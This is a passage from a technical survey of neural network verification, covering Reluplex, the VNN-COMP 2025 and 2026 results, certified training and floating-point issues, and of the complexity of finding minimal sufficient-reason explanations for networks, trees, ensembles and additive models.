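In 2017, dedicated verifiers could handle networks with at most 10 to 20 hidden units. Katz and colleagues tested Reluplex on 45 networks from a prototype collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft, each with 300 ReLUs in six hidden layers. Each network takes five inputs describing the distance, directions and speeds of two aircraft. It scores five possible advisories, such as "clear of conflict" and "strong right", and selects the one with the lowest score. The engineers hoped to replace a lookup table of more than 2 gigabytes with networks totaling less than 3 megabytes, but they could not prove by simulation that the networks never give dangerous advice.

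Reluplex delays splitting for as long as it can. It lets a unit's output temporarily differ from the value its weighted sum implies, repairs these mismatches one at a time, and splits on a unit only after repairing it five times. Katz and colleagues often found that after Reluplex had split on about 10% of the units, the tightened bounds settled all the others.

One property limited the "clear of conflict" score when the other aircraft is far away and much slower. Reluplex proved it for 41 networks in a total of 4.6 days, with an average of about 37,000 splits per network, and timed out on the other four. Two properties about an aircraft directly ahead took averages of 5 and 11 minutes per network. Reluplex also timed out on the property that one network never advises a strong turn when the vertical separation is large.

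The International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP), held every year since 2020, still uses these networks. In *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026) report that three tools answered all 186 questions about them within a limit of 116 seconds per question, including those on which Reluplex had timed out. One of these tools, PyRAT, took one to three seconds on each of the first 45 questions. Faster hardware accounts for some of this progress, but nnenum answered 183 of the questions without a GPU.

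### The competition record

*The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*, by Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025), lists seven ranked tools and 25 benchmarks (sets of questions), each normally limited to six hours of computing per tool. The organisers run every tool on rented machines of equal cost, with at most one GPU. A correct answer earns 10 points and an incorrect one loses 150, which discourages guessing. α,β-CROWN won, ahead of NeuralSAT and PyRAT.

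In 2026, 13 tools took part, and α,β-CROWN won, as it has every year since 2021. It answered 3,164 of the 3,373 questions in the main track. The runner-up, Vibecheck, answered 3,108 with no penalties. Two researchers at Stony Brook University built it in two months using the coding assistant Claude Code.

| Benchmark in 2026 | Parameters | Inputs | Time per question | Most answers by one tool |
|---|---|---|---|---|
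| Sentence classification | 4,000 | 30 | 20 seconds | 1,080 of 1,080 |
| Aircraft collision avoidance | 13,000 | 5 | 116 seconds | 186 of 186 |
| Encoded 3-SAT formulas | up to 35,000 | 2 to 100 | about 100 seconds | 100 of 100 |
| Small vision transformers | 68,000 to 76,000 | 3,072 | 100 seconds | 200 of 200 (next best: 123) |
| CIFAR-100 images | 2.5 to 3.8 million | 3,072 | 100 seconds | 160 of 200 |
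| TinyImageNet images | 3.6 million | 9,408 | 100 seconds | 178 of 200 |
| VGG-16 image classifier | 138 million | 150,528 | 20 minutes on average | 18 of 18 |

Almost a third of the questions concern the tiny sentence classifiers. Without those questions, the winner's share falls from 94% to 91%. The people who propose benchmarks choose the questions, so neither figure is a success rate for networks in general. For some image benchmarks, they removed questions that a quick bound could settle, which makes the remaining set harder. They also shrank some networks so that verifiers could handle them. The vision transformers, for instance, have only two or three layers.

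A network's parameter count does not reliably predict how hard it is to verify. α,β-CROWN proved all 18 properties of VGG-16, which has 138 million parameters, but only 123 of 200 properties of transformers with fewer than 80,000. Some of the VGG-16 properties allow only one pixel to change, whereas the transformer properties allow every pixel to change slightly. Transformers also contain operations that are harder to bound than a ReLU.

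ACT, which got the perfect score on the transformers, finished tenth in the main track and answered only a quarter of the CIFAR-100 questions. The proposers had removed the transformer questions for which an attack found a counterexample, so a tool that wrongly answered "verified" every time could avoid a penalty. Ladner and colleagues warn that this benchmark may not expose unsound tools. ACT's answers may all be correct, but its score is weak evidence of that.

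The tools also struggled with traffic-sign classifiers whose weights are mostly restricted to +1 and −1. α,β-CROWN found counterexamples for 36 of the 45 properties, and no tool proved any of the other nine. *Probabilistically Tightened Linear Relaxation-based Perturbation Analysis* answers some competition questions that exact tools leave open, but with at least 99% confidence rather than a proof.

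The 3-SAT benchmark uses one-hidden-layer networks much like those in the hardness proofs. Four tools answered all 100 questions. NP-hardness has little effect here because the formulas are random and have at most 100 variables, which is small for 3-SAT. Even so, two other tools, NNV and n2v, found satisfying assignments for all 50 satisfiable formulas but could not prove any of the other 50 unsatisfiable.

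The same contrast between finding a counterexample and proving that none exists appears across the whole competition. A deliberately basic entry called SuperSimple runs a standard attack and then computes bounds with optimised slopes, without using branch and bound. It answered 46% of all questions without a GPU. It found 1,007 counterexamples to the winner's 1,182, but only 544 proofs to the winner's 1,982, so branch and bound mostly adds proofs.

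### Language models and more processors

Current language models are far beyond this range. GPT-3, from 2020, had 175 billion parameters, more than a thousand times as many as VGG-16 and more than two million times as many as the competition's vision transformers. The largest models with downloadable weights have about a trillion. Each competition question also covers only a single run of a network on a fixed-size input, whereas a language model runs once for every word or part of a word it generates.

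The sentence-classification benchmark comes closest to language models. A language model turns each sentence into a list of numbers, and a network with 128 hidden units classifies the list. One of the tasks is to recognise when a user is asking a chatbot whether it is human. The verifiers check only the small network, on the smallest box that contains the number lists for a sentence and a set of its paraphrases. A certificate covers every point in that box, but a new paraphrase may fall outside it. α,β-CROWN found misclassified points in 662 of the 1,080 boxes, but some of these points may not correspond to any sentence.

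Memory is one obstacle to verifying larger networks, because standard tools keep the weights and the coefficients of the bounds on a single GPU. Vorobyov and Ilyushin spread this data over two GPUs by adapting two techniques used to train large models. Dividing both the weights and the coefficients reduced peak memory for one very wide network from 26.8 to 13.5 gigabytes. But their version falls back on interval bounds inside the divided parts of deeper networks, and for one six-layer network this moved the output bounds by more than 700.

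Their other technique divides only the weights and reassembles each layer's matrix when it is needed. The bounds were identical to the last bit, and peak memory fell by 34% to 39% on wide networks. But the technique saved no memory in a branch-and-bound test, where the network's weights took up only 1.5 megabytes. The slopes α took up about 1.5 gigabytes, because each case needs its own slopes for the undecided units. Vorobyov and Ilyushin tested only two GPUs and report no gain in speed.

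Dividing the cases among many GPUs would save time. But if each round of splitting doubles the number of cases, doubling the number of GPUs allows only one more round in the same time, so a thousand GPUs would allow about ten more rounds than one GPU.

### Few undecided units

The number of splits depends mainly on how many units have a weighted sum that can take either sign within the perturbation set. If there are u such units, there are at most 2^u cases, however many units the network has. In a small ball around one input, most weighted sums may be too far from 0 to change sign.

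The path network from the vertex-cover proof is an example. Its weighted sums, 1 − x₁ − x₂ and 1 − x₂ − x₃, are both positive when every input is within ε of the origin and ε is below ½. The network is robust only for ε below 3/8, so whenever it is robust, a verifier can prove this without splits.

The networks in the hardness proofs differ from trained networks. In Sälzer and Lange's function F, the weighted sums of the units ReLU(½ − xᵢ) and ReLU(xᵢ − ½) are all 0 at the centre of the box, so these units are undecided in every ball around it, however small. There is no obvious reason for so many units in a trained network to switch exactly at the input around which it is being verified.

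A verifier relies only on the bounds it computes for each weighted sum. If the bounds in an early layer are loose, units in later layers can look undecided even though they never change sign. Tighter bounds therefore reduce the number of splits, because they settle more cases immediately and leave fewer units to split on.

One benchmark in the competition tests how much undecided units matter. It uses a program called Relusplitter, which rewrites a network to compute the same function with more undecided units. For example, if a weighted sum z always lies between 1 and 3, its ReLU outputs z and needs no split. But z also equals 2 + ReLU(z − 2) − ReLU(2 − z), which has two undecided units. Of the benchmark's 120 questions, which cover both original and rewritten networks, α,β-CROWN and Vibecheck answered all, while SuperSimple answered 52. Much of the difficulty can therefore come from how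 a network is written.

### The cost of training for verifiability

Engineers can also train a network to be easy to verify. Ordinary training adjusts the weights to reduce the error on each training image, and certified training also reduces an upper bound on the error anywhere in a ball around that image. This favours weights for which the bounds are tight and few units are undecided.

Konstantin Kaulen, one of the competition's organisers, contributed six image classifiers trained in this way. The table shows their accuracy on unchanged images, the share of test images for which α,β-CROWN certified that the label was correct under every change of at most ε per pixel, and the share on which it timed out after 1,000 seconds.

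| Images and ε | Network | Accuracy | Certified | Out of time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | standard width | 83.5% | 66.0% | 6.6% |
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | wide | 85.4% | 60.3% | 14.3% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | standard width | 57.2% | 35.5% | 1.3% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | wide | 57.7% | 34.6% | 1.3% |
| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | standard width | 41.2% | 27.8% | 2.4% |
| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | wide | 41.9% | 28.4% | 4.0% |

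Good classifiers without any certificate label more than 95% of CIFAR-10 images correctly. Training for ε = 2/255 therefore lowers accuracy by at least ten percentage points, and training for ε = 8/255 lowers it by almost forty. The networks trained for 8/255 are easier to verify at that radius than the networks trained for 2/255 are at theirs, presumably because their training put more weight on the bounds. An engineer therefore has to choose between a more accurate network and one whose robustness a verifier can establish.

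The timeouts also make networks hard to compare. For ε = 2/255 on CIFAR-10, the standard network classifies between 66.0% and 72.6% of images robustly, and the wide network between 60.3% and 74.6%, depending on the answers to the questions that timed out. Either network could therefore be the more robust. Across all six networks, 2,994 of 60,000 questions timed out, using about 35 days of computing time.

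Kaulen chose 60 questions from this collection for the 2026 competition, deliberately including many slow ones and 18 that had timed out. α,β-CROWN answered 38 within time limits that averaged six minutes, and Vibecheck answered 33. So even the best tools can fail to answer questions about networks trained for verification.

### Do hard networks depend on exact weights?

The hope that tiny random changes to the weights make hard networks easy to verify has a precedent in linear programming. The simplex method can take exponential time to solve a linear program, but Daniel Spielman and Shang-Hua Teng proved in 2004 that its expected time becomes polynomial if small random noise is added to any linear program. This kind of argument, called smoothed analysis, helps explain why the method works so well in practice.

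Soltanalian's theorem about random noise of size 2⁻¹¹ rules out such a guarantee for exact verification of ReLU networks, under a standard assumption. Suppose that the three parts of a clause have the values a, b and c, where a part is x for a plain variable and 1 − x for a negated one. The four ReLUs for that clause then contribute

⅔ · [ReLU(a − ½) + ReLU(b − ½) + ReLU(c − ½)] − ReLU((a + b + c)/3 − ⅓).

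If k ≥ 1 parts are true, the first three units contribute k/3 and the fourth subtracts (k − 1)/3, leaving ⅓ for any such k. If no part is true, the total is 0. Setting every input to ½, which invalidated the original proof by Katz and colleagues, now gives −1/6 per clause.

The proof uses formulas that are either satisfiable or far from satisfiable, two cases that Johan Håstad had proved NP-hard to tell apart. For a formula with m clauses, the maximum output is at least m/60 away from the threshold.

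Changing a weight or bias moves the output by at most twice the size of the change. Soltanalian adds up these effects over the whole network to bound the total shift, and this bound averages at most about 0.009m. Because the bound is a sum of many independent random terms, it rarely exceeds its average by much, so the noise seldom changes the correct answer.

The argument works because the margin grows with the number of clauses. An ordinary hardness proof for 3-SAT must also cover formulas in which the best assignment leaves only one clause false. The margin would then be 1/6 for formulas of any length, and the limit on the effect of the noise could exceed it once a formula had about 19 clauses. In Soltanalian's numerical tests, the amount of noise such a network could provably tolerate shrank in proportion to the network's size.

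Suppose that some exact verifier had polynomial expected running time on the noisy version of every network. One could then distinguish the two kinds of formula by building the network, adding the noise and running the verifier for up to 100 times its expected running time. This would fail with a probability of about 2%, including a small allowance for imperfect random numbers. Every problem in NP would therefore belong to BPP, the class of problems that randomised algorithms can solve in polynomial time with a small chance of error. Most theorists believe that BPP does not contain all of NP.

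The theorem shows that a network's hardness does not always depend on exact weight values, but it only considers noise added to networks designed to be hard. The noise is about 0.05% of their largest weights, and the units ReLU(a − ½) still switch near the middle of the box, so they remain undecided. Networks with few inputs, few undecided units or wide margins created by training could still be fast to verify. If trained networks are easier to verify, features like these must explain why, because the lack of exact coincidences in their weights is not enough.

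### Real numbers and floating-point numbers

The theorems treat a network as a function of real numbers, whereas a computer stores each number with a limited number of digits and rounds after almost every operation. Consider the network

g(x) = ReLU(x + 100,000,000) − 100,000,000.

In exact arithmetic, g(x) equals x for every x between −1 and 1. In the common 32-bit format, neighbouring numbers near 100 million are 8 apart, so adding x to a number that large leaves it unchanged, and the computer outputs 0 for all these x. A proof that g(1) = 1 would therefore be correct for the mathematical function but wrong for the program. Trained networks rarely contain such extreme numbers, but small rounding errors can still flip a label when the score is very close to the threshold.

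Rounding also affects the verifier's own calculations. Katz and colleagues used floating-point arithmetic in Reluplex because exact fractions are usually at least ten times slower. They measured the accumulated error every 5,000 steps and rebuilt the equations if it exceeded 10⁻⁶. They acknowledge this makes the results more trustworthy but does not guarantee they are correct. A safer approach is to round every lower bound down and every upper bound up, so the computed range always contains the true one. PyRAT's developers say their tool is sound for floating-point arithmetic on a CPU, but they do not say the same of its GPU version.

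Ladner and colleagues describe how rounding led to contradictory answers in the competition. Earlier rules accepted a counterexample that missed the stated conditions by a small tolerance, so one tool could prove a property while another submitted an input just outside the permitted set, and both answers could count as correct. Since 2026, the input must lie exactly within the set, and the organisers compute the output with a fixed version of one program. If the output meets the conditions for a counterexample only to within 10⁻⁴, the tool still gets its points, but its answer can't be used to penalise a tool that claims a proof. The fixed program also computes with rounded numbers, so its result on a borderline case is reproducible but may not be mathematically correct.

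Verifiers also contain ordinary bugs, and they are penalized for these and for rounding errors without distinction. One tool, Agate, received 955 penalties in 2026, which its developer attributes partly to a late mistake in the code that writes out counterexamples. A wrong claim of safety is harder to notice than a bad counterexample, so one benchmark contains planted counterexamples that standard attacks tend to miss. α,β-CROWN found 45 of them and received one penalty, while Vibecheck found 39 and received none.

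A proof over the real numbers still guarantees the label computed by the running program if the proved score stays farther from the threshold than the program's largest possible rounding error. To bound that error, an engineer must know the number format and the order in which the computer adds the terms, and both can change when the same network moves to another chip or a new version of the software.

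## Why is a smallest explanation harder to find than to check?

A verifier can check explanations as well as safety claims. Suppose a bank's network refuses a loan, and an official says the applicant's income and debts were enough to cause the refusal. The official is right if the network refuses every application with the same income and debts. This is a claim about a set of inputs, so a verifier can test it. But if nobody has proposed an explanation, someone must first choose which features to hold fixed, and that choice is probably hard even with a perfect verifier.

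### Sufficient reasons in the three-input network

A set of features is a sufficient reason for an output if fixing their values guarantees that output. The example network, (x₁ or x₂) and (x₂ or x₃), has eight sets of features, and its output at (0,0,0) is 0. For each set, the table shows whether the output can change to 1 while the features in the set stay fixed at 0, and if so, gives values for the other features that change it.

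| Features fixed at 0 | Completion with output 1 | Sufficient reason? |
|---|---|---|
| none | (0,1,0) | no |
| x₁ | (0,1,0) | no |
| x₂ | (1,0,1) | no |
| x₃ | (0,1,0) | no |
| x₁ and x₃ | (0,1,0) | no |
| x₁ and x₂ | none | yes |
| x₂ and x₃ | none | yes |
| all three | none | yes |

Fixing x₁ and x₂ makes the first clause false, and fixing x₂ and x₃ makes the second clause false. No single feature guarantees the output, so the smallest sufficient reasons have two features. Fixing every feature guarantees the output of any network but doesn't explain it.

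At (1,1,1) the output is 1, and x₂ alone is a sufficient reason. The pair x₁ and x₃ is also a sufficient reason, and it is subset-minimal (removing either feature would make it insufficient) but not a smallest one.

The networks built from vertex cover output 1 exactly when the nodes with value 1 touch every edge. At the input where every feature is 1, the worst completion sets all the free features to 0, so a set of features is a sufficient reason exactly when its nodes form a vertex cover. Finding a smallest reason is therefore NP-hard, even though running the network once on that completion is enough to check a proposed reason. The problem is harder for ReLU networks in general, because the worst completion is not known in advance.

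### Checking is verification, and finding adds a search

To check a proposed reason, a verifier must show that all its completions have the same label. Barceló and colleagues prove that this is coNP-complete, even when the proposed reason is the empty set. Suppose a 3-SAT formula is false when all its variables are 0. (If it is true there, we already know that it is satisfiable.) The network for this formula, with one hidden unit per clause, outputs 0 at the all-zero input. The empty set is a sufficient reason for this output exactly when the network outputs 0 on every input, which means that no assignment satisfies the formula. Their proof uses the equivalent problem of recognising formulas that are always true.

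Finding a sufficient reason with at most k features adds a search over sets of features to the task of checking one set. A sufficient reason stays sufficient when features are added, so the search only has to cover sets of exactly k features. With 100 features and k = 10, a verifier that took one second per set would need about 550,000 years to check them all.

A cleverer search might avoid most of this work, so the count alone does not prove that the problem is hard. Barceló and colleagues prove that it is Sigma-2-complete by a reduction from a problem called shortest implicant core. This problem concerns formulas that join several terms with "or", where each term joins variables or negated variables with "and". Making one term true makes the whole formula true. Given the last term and a number k, the question is whether some k of its parts already force the formula to be true, whatever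 the remaining variables do. Christopher Umans had proved that this problem is Sigma-2-complete. Here is an example:

(c and p and q) or (not c and r and s) or (p and q and r and s).

The last term has four parts, and no three of them are enough. For example, if only p, q and r are held true, setting c and s to 0 makes the formula false. The answer for k = 3 is therefore no.

The obvious translation gives the wrong answer because the input must assign a value to c as well as to p, q, r and s. That translation is to build a network for the formula and find a sufficient reason of at most three features at an input where p, q, r and s are all 1. Such a reason always exists, since c, p and q form one if c is 1, and c, r and s form one if c is 0. But both reasons use c, which does not appear in the last term.

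Barceló and colleagues solve this by replacing each variable outside the last term with k + 1 copies, so that a reason with k features can't fix them all. They write k + 1 versions of the formula, with one copy of each such variable in each version, and join the versions with "and". In the example, this gives variables c₁ to c₄ and four versions that share p, q, r and s. A reason with three features leaves at least one copy of c free, so it must guarantee that copy's version is true using only p, q, r and s, which is the original problem. No three features can do this, so the translation now gives the right answer. Since k is smaller than the number of parts in the last term, the new formula is only moderately longer than the old one, and a ReLU network can simulate it.

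### Sufficient reasons and flipping sets

If a verifier answered every question instantly, finding the minimum change required would be easy, but finding a smallest sufficient reason would probably still be hard. Refaeli, Elboher and colleagues (2026), in *Do Feature Interactions Break Explainability?*, point out that under standard assumptions a polynomial number of verifier calls cannot solve the problem in every case. If it could, questions with three or more alternating layers of "there is" and "for all" would be no harder than Sigma-2 questions, which theorists consider very unlikely. Refaeli and colleagues conclude that the worst case takes exponentially many calls, but the assumption rules out only a polynomial number.

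When a verifier rejects a proposed reason, its counterexample rules out that set and also limits the remaining choices. A flipping set is any set of features that can change the output while all other features stay fixed. At (0,0,0), the flipping sets of the example network are {x₂}, {x₁, x₃} and every set that contains one of these.

A set of features is a sufficient reason exactly when it shares a feature with every flipping set. If it missed a flipping set entirely, the features in that flipping set would all be free, and changing them would change the output. Conversely, if a set is not a sufficient reason, some completion flips the output, and the features that changed form a flipping set that shares no feature with it. In the example, {x₁, x₂} and {x₂, x₃} each share a feature with {x₂} and with {x₁, x₃}.

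*On Relating 'Why?' and 'Why Not?' Explanations* (2020) derives this link from an older result about contradictory formulas. It follows that a feature belongs to some subset-minimal reason exactly when it belongs to some subset-minimal flipping set, as *Logic-Based Explainability in Machine Learning* (2022) explains. *On Formal Counterfactual Explanations* (2026) gives a small example in which changing either feature 2 or feature 3 alone can flip the output, so the only subset-minimal reason contains both.

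A program can use the link to search for a smallest reason while collecting flipping sets from the verifier's counterexamples. For the example network at (0,0,0), the search can go like this:

1. The program proposes the empty set. The verifier returns (0,1,0), so {x₂} is a flipping set.
2. The smallest set that meets {x₂} is {x₂} itself. The verifier returns (1,0,1), so {x₁, x₃} is a flipping set too.
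3. The program proposes {x₁, x₂}, which meets both flipping sets and is as small as possible. The verifier confirms it.

No smaller reason exists, because no single feature is in both flipping sets. Each proposal requires solving another NP-hard problem, finding a smallest set that contains at least one feature from every listed flipping set. *Formally Explaining Neural Networks within Reactive Systems* (2023) notes that modern optimisation software can often solve this problem in practice, and that this approach is often faster than searching for smallest reasons directly.

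However, the list of flipping sets can be enormous. For the vertex-cover network of 50 separate edges, each subset-minimal flipping set at the all-zero input contains one end of each edge, so there are 2^50 of them, about 10^15. Yet the two ends of any edge form a smallest sufficient reason. A search that happens to pick the right flipping sets needs only a few of them, but nobody knows a rule that always picks the right ones.

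Decision trees avoid this problem. Each leaf with the other label gives one flipping set, which contains the features whose current values disagree with the path to that leaf. *On the Explanatory Power of Decision Trees* (2021) shows that all the subset-minimal flipping sets can therefore be listed in polynomial time. The tree for the example network has two leaves with output 1, which give {x₂} and {x₁, x₃}. The only hard part left is to find a smallest set that shares at least one feature with every set on the list, which is a problem in NP.

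### What the other features may do

When an explanation leaves out a feature, we have to specify what values that free feature can take. Bassan, Eliav and Gur compare several options in *Explain Yourself, Briefly!* (2025). In the version used so far, which they call robust, the free features can take any value in some range. In the baseline version, each free feature takes one value chosen in advance. For a language model, this might mean replacing every missing word with the "mask" symbol used in training.

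Checking a reason against a baseline takes one run of the network, so finding a smallest one is in NP. The vertex-cover networks show that it is also NP-hard, because a baseline of 0 gives the worst completion when every feature is 1. Bassan and colleagues prove NP-completeness with a different reduction, from the satisfiability of formulas. They also prove that the robust version is Sigma-2-complete for real-valued inputs, whether the free features can take any value or only values within ε of their present ones. For such inputs, checking a reason becomes the reachability problem that Sälzer and Lange placed in NP, with yes and no swapped. (A third version, in which the output must hold with high probability, is also at least NP-hard.)

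The baseline version is easier because it guarantees less. At (0,0,0), suppose the baseline is (1,0,1). Fixing x₁ alone gives the input (0,0,1), where the output is still 0, so x₁ is a baseline sufficient reason. Changing x₂ can still flip the output, but x₂ is 0 in this baseline, so that change isn't tested. With the baseline (1,1,1), the smallest reasons have two features again, so the explanation of a decision can depend on the baseline.

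With a baseline, adding a feature to a sufficient reason can make it insufficient. At (0,1,0), the output is 1. With the baseline (1,0,1), the empty set is sufficient because the output at the baseline is also 1, but fixing x₁ at 0 gives (0,0,1), where the output is 0. This cannot happen when the other features vary freely.

The size of a smallest sufficient reason also depends on how far the free features may move. If the features of the example network are real-valued and may move by at most 0.3 from (0,0,0), the output never changes, so the empty set is a sufficient reason. If they may move by up to 1, every smallest reason has two features. An explanation that covers only a small ball can therefore leave out a feature that matters for larger changes.

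Bassan and colleagues also warn that mixing an input's original values with replacement values can produce inputs unlike anything in the training data. An image with half its pixels replaced may not resemble any photograph. A reason might then include a pixel only because the network behaves oddly on such images.

Accepting a reason close to the smallest does not generally make the problem easy. For n features, Bassan and colleagues prove that finding a robust reason within a factor of n^(½−δ) of the smallest is Sigma-2-hard for every δ > 0. For baseline reasons, finding one within even a factor of n^(1−δ) is NP-hard. This leaves little room to improve on the set of all n features, which is already within a factor of n of the smallest reason if that reason is not empty. Bassan and colleagues note that these limits do not directly apply to the running time of heuristic methods, which do not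 guarantee any such factor.

### Complexity as a measure of interpretability

Many researchers say that linear models and decision trees are more interpretable than neural networks, but they disagree about what "interpretable" means. Barceló and colleagues define the comparison mathematically. For a given question, one class of models is more interpretable than another if answering the question is in one complexity class for the first and hard for a strictly higher class for the second. Their results cover neural networks, linear classifiers and decision diagrams, which are like decision trees except that branches may merge. In the diagrams they study, no path tests the same feature twice.

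| Question | Decision diagrams | Linear classifiers | ReLU networks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Can at most k flips change the output? | P | P | NP-complete |
| Is this set a sufficient reason? | P | P | coNP-complete |
| Is there a sufficient reason of at most k features? | NP-complete | P | Sigma-2-complete |
| How many completions have output 1? | P | #P-complete | #P-complete |

For linear classifiers, sorting the features by how much each can lower the score also finds a smallest sufficient reason. The method fixes the features with the largest possible losses first and stops when the remaining losses cannot change the label. In the earlier example with weights (3, −5, −2) and a score of 7, the first feature can lower the score by 3, the second by 5 and the third not at all. Together they can lower it by 8, which would change the label. Fixing the second feature leaves a possible loss of only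 3, so this feature alone is a sufficient reason.

The table supports the common opinion that neural networks are harder to interpret than simpler models. Under standard assumptions, every question is strictly harder for networks than for decision diagrams, and all but the counting question are strictly harder for networks than for linear classifiers. Barceló and colleagues got this result with realistic questions, since people often ask for small changes and short reasons. But the table does not rank trees against linear classifiers, because finding smallest reasons is easier for linear classifiers and counting is easier for trees.

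Trees also pose the first difficulty for the proposal. Finding a smallest sufficient reason for a single decision tree is NP-complete, even though many people regard such a tree as the standard example of an interpretable model. The proof starts from the problem of choosing at most k nodes in a directed graph without cycles so that every other node has an arrow from a chosen one. Each node becomes a feature, and the input sets every feature to 1.

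The tree tests the nodes along a main path, starting with those that come last in the direction of the arrows. If a node's feature is 1, the path continues. If it is 0, a side branch tests the nodes with arrows into that node and outputs 1 if any of them is 1, and 0 otherwise. The all-ones input gives output 1, and a set of features guarantees this output exactly when every node outside the set has an arrow from a node inside it. Finding a smallest sufficient reason therefore solves the graph problem.

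Reading the tests on the path to a tree's leaf still gives a sufficient reason. At (0,0,0), the example tree tests x₂ and then x₁, and these two features guarantee the output. The path may contain unnecessary features, but removing them one at a time is easy for a tree. The NP-hardness applies only to finding a shortest possible reason.

### Simple parts, hard combinations

Combining simple models can make explanations harder to find. In *What makes an Ensemble (Un) Interpretable?*, Bassan, Amir and colleagues (2025) study ensembles, in which several models vote on the label. Finding a smallest sufficient reason is Sigma-2-complete for ensembles of decision trees or linear classifiers, as it is for neural networks. Making each tree or linear classifier very small does not help if the ensemble can contain many of them.

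Checking a sufficient reason is coNP-complete for an ensemble of just two linear classifiers. The proof uses the subset-sum problem, which asks whether some of a list of numbers add up to a given total. For the numbers 3, 5 and 8 and the total 11, the first classifier outputs 1 if 3x₁ + 5x₂ + 8x₃ is at least 11, and the second outputs 1 if it is at most 11. Suppose the ensemble outputs 1 only when both classifiers do. It then outputs 0 at (0,0,0), and the empty set is a sufficient reason for that output exactly when no selection of the numbers adds up to 11. Since 3 and 8 add up to 11, the empty set is not sufficient here. Finding a smallest sufficient reason is Sigma-2-complete with just five linear classifiers.

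The subset-sum proof needs weights with many digits. If the numbers are small, a program can solve the problem quickly by listing every possible total. So the result for two classifiers does not imply that two linear classifiers are hard to explain when their weights have few digits.

Checking a reason is easier when there are few trees. With k trees of m leaves each, there are at most m^k ways to choose one leaf from each tree, and a program can check a reason by going through them. Three trees with 100 leaves each give a million combinations, whereas 100 trees with four leaves each give about 10^60. Bassan and colleagues therefore recommend a few deep trees over many shallow ones where explanations matter. The explanations are then easier to compute, but a person may find a tree with 100 leaves harder to read than one with four.

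For additive models, the difficulty of finding a smallest reason can also depend on the type of input. An additive model computes a separate function of each feature and adds the results to get the score. *Additive Models Explained* (Bassan, Moshkovitz and Katz, 2025) shows that smallest reasons are easy to find if each feature has a short fixed list of possible values. A program can try every value of each feature to find that feature's largest possible loss, then sort the features as for a linear classifier.

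If the features are continuous and each curve comes from a neural network, checking a reason and finding a smallest one are both coNP-complete. The difficulty is finding the lowest point of a curve, since a deep network with one input can have exponentially many bends. If the curves are splines, made of a moderate number of simple polynomial pieces, both problems are in P again. Rounding every input to one of a few values would therefore move the problems from a hard class to an easy one for the same kind of model, although its curves might look much the same.

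Finding a smallest reason is Sigma-2-hard for ordinary neural networks, but additive models avoid the search that makes it so hard, even when a neural network computes each feature's contribution. The algorithm in *Provably Explaining Neural Additive Models* (Bassan, Elboher and colleagues, 2026) first uses a verifier to bound each feature's possible loss closely enough to sort the features. A binary search then finds how many of the top features a smallest reason needs, which takes about seven verifier calls for 100 features.

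This sorting method fails if the model also contains functions of several features, because the loss from freeing one feature then depends on which others are free. Refaeli and colleagues prove that finding a smallest reason becomes Sigma-2-hard again, even if each function depends on at most a fixed number of features. The problem becomes easier if the features split into small groups with no functions connecting different groups. A group of s features has only 2^s subsets, so a verifier can bound the loss for each subset, and an optimisation program can then choose the best combination across groups.

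The proposal also conflicts with the common view that nearest-neighbour classifiers are self-interpretable. These classifiers label an input by a majority vote of the k most similar training examples, and many authors treat those examples as the explanation. Barceló, Kozachinskiy and colleagues (2026) object in *Explaining k-Nearest Neighbors* that an example with hundreds of features may not show which ones mattered. For Boolean features and k of at least 3, finding a smallest sufficient reason is Sigma-2-complete. For k = 1, checking a reason is easy and finding a smallest one is NP-hard. Even so, in experiments with k = 1, Barceló and colleagues computed explanations in under two minutes for datasets with hundreds of features and thousands of examples, including for some NP-hard questions.

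These results are a reason to apply the measure only to a particular question, model class and type of input. Barceló and colleagues do not present it as the definitive notion of interpretability. They acknowledge that most definitions refer to human understanding, that their rankings depend on the questions chosen, and that they consider only worst cases. They study explanations of single decisions, not of what a model has learned in general, and suggest looking for other parameters that better predict how hard a model is to explain in practice.

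A smallest sufficient reason can be easy to compute but hard for a person to learn from. Suppose a linear classifier has 1,001 Boolean features and outputs 1 if at least 501 of them are 1. At the input where every feature is 1, a computer can find a smallest sufficient reason almost instantly, but that reason is a list of 501 features. A person would learn far more from being told the rule.

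## Do probabilities or Shapley values make explanation easier?

A sufficient reason must guarantee the output however the other features change, so the classifier that required at least 501 of its 1,001 features to be 1 had no reason shorter than 501 features. But if only 51 features stay at 1 and a fair coin sets each of the others, the output is still 1 about 95% of the time. Accepting a 95% guarantee therefore makes the explanation about a tenth as long. The reduction can be much smaller. If the output is 1 only when at least 990 features are 1, a smallest sufficient reason has 990 features, and a 95% guarantee still requires 985.

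In the three-input example network at (0,0,0), a sufficient reason needs two features. Fixing only x₂ at 0 leaves four possible inputs, and all of them except (1,0,1) have output 0. If x₁ and x₃ are independent and equally likely to be 0 or 1, the output therefore stays 0 with probability 75%. If each is instead 1 with probability 10%, both are 1 in only 1% of cases, and the probability rises to 99%.

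Shapley values score each feature by its average effect on the output, rather than selecting a set of features. Like probabilistic explanations, they replace a worst case with an average. An average is at least as hard to compute exactly as a worst case, but much easier to estimate.

### Counting completions

Computing such a probability exactly requires counting completions. This is easy for a decision tree because each input reaches exactly one leaf, so the counts for separate leaves can be added. In the example tree, the leaf for x₂ = 1 outputs 1 and covers four of the eight inputs. The other leaf with output 1 comes after tests of all three features, so it covers one input, and the tree outputs 1 on five inputs in total.

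The counting problem is #P-complete for ReLU networks, because the network that translates a 3-SAT formula outputs 1 exactly on the satisfying assignments. Counting is just as hard for linear classifiers, which Barceló and colleagues show using the knapsack problem of counting how many selections of items fit within a weight limit. If the items weigh 3, 5 and 8 and the limit is 10, five selections fit, including the empty one. A linear classifier with the score 10 − 3x₁ − 5x₂ − 8x₃ outputs 1 on exactly those five. Counting the selections that fit is #P-complete, even though finding one is trivial.

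This proof, like the subset-sum proof for two linear classifiers, needs weights with many digits. With 100 whole-number weights of at most 1,000, no total exceeds 100,000, so a program can record how many selections reach each total. Small weights don't make the problem easier for networks, because the translation from 3-SAT uses only small weights.

Even when the weights have many digits, an algorithm can compute the count for a linear classifier to within any chosen percentage in polynomial time, without using randomness. One such algorithm rounds the counts instead of the weights. It uses a list of counts that grows in steps of 0.01% and records, for each count, the smallest weight limit at which at least that many selections fit. With 100 features, the counts go up to 2^100, but the list has only about 700,000 entries, and the rounding errors from adding 100 features compound to about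 1%.

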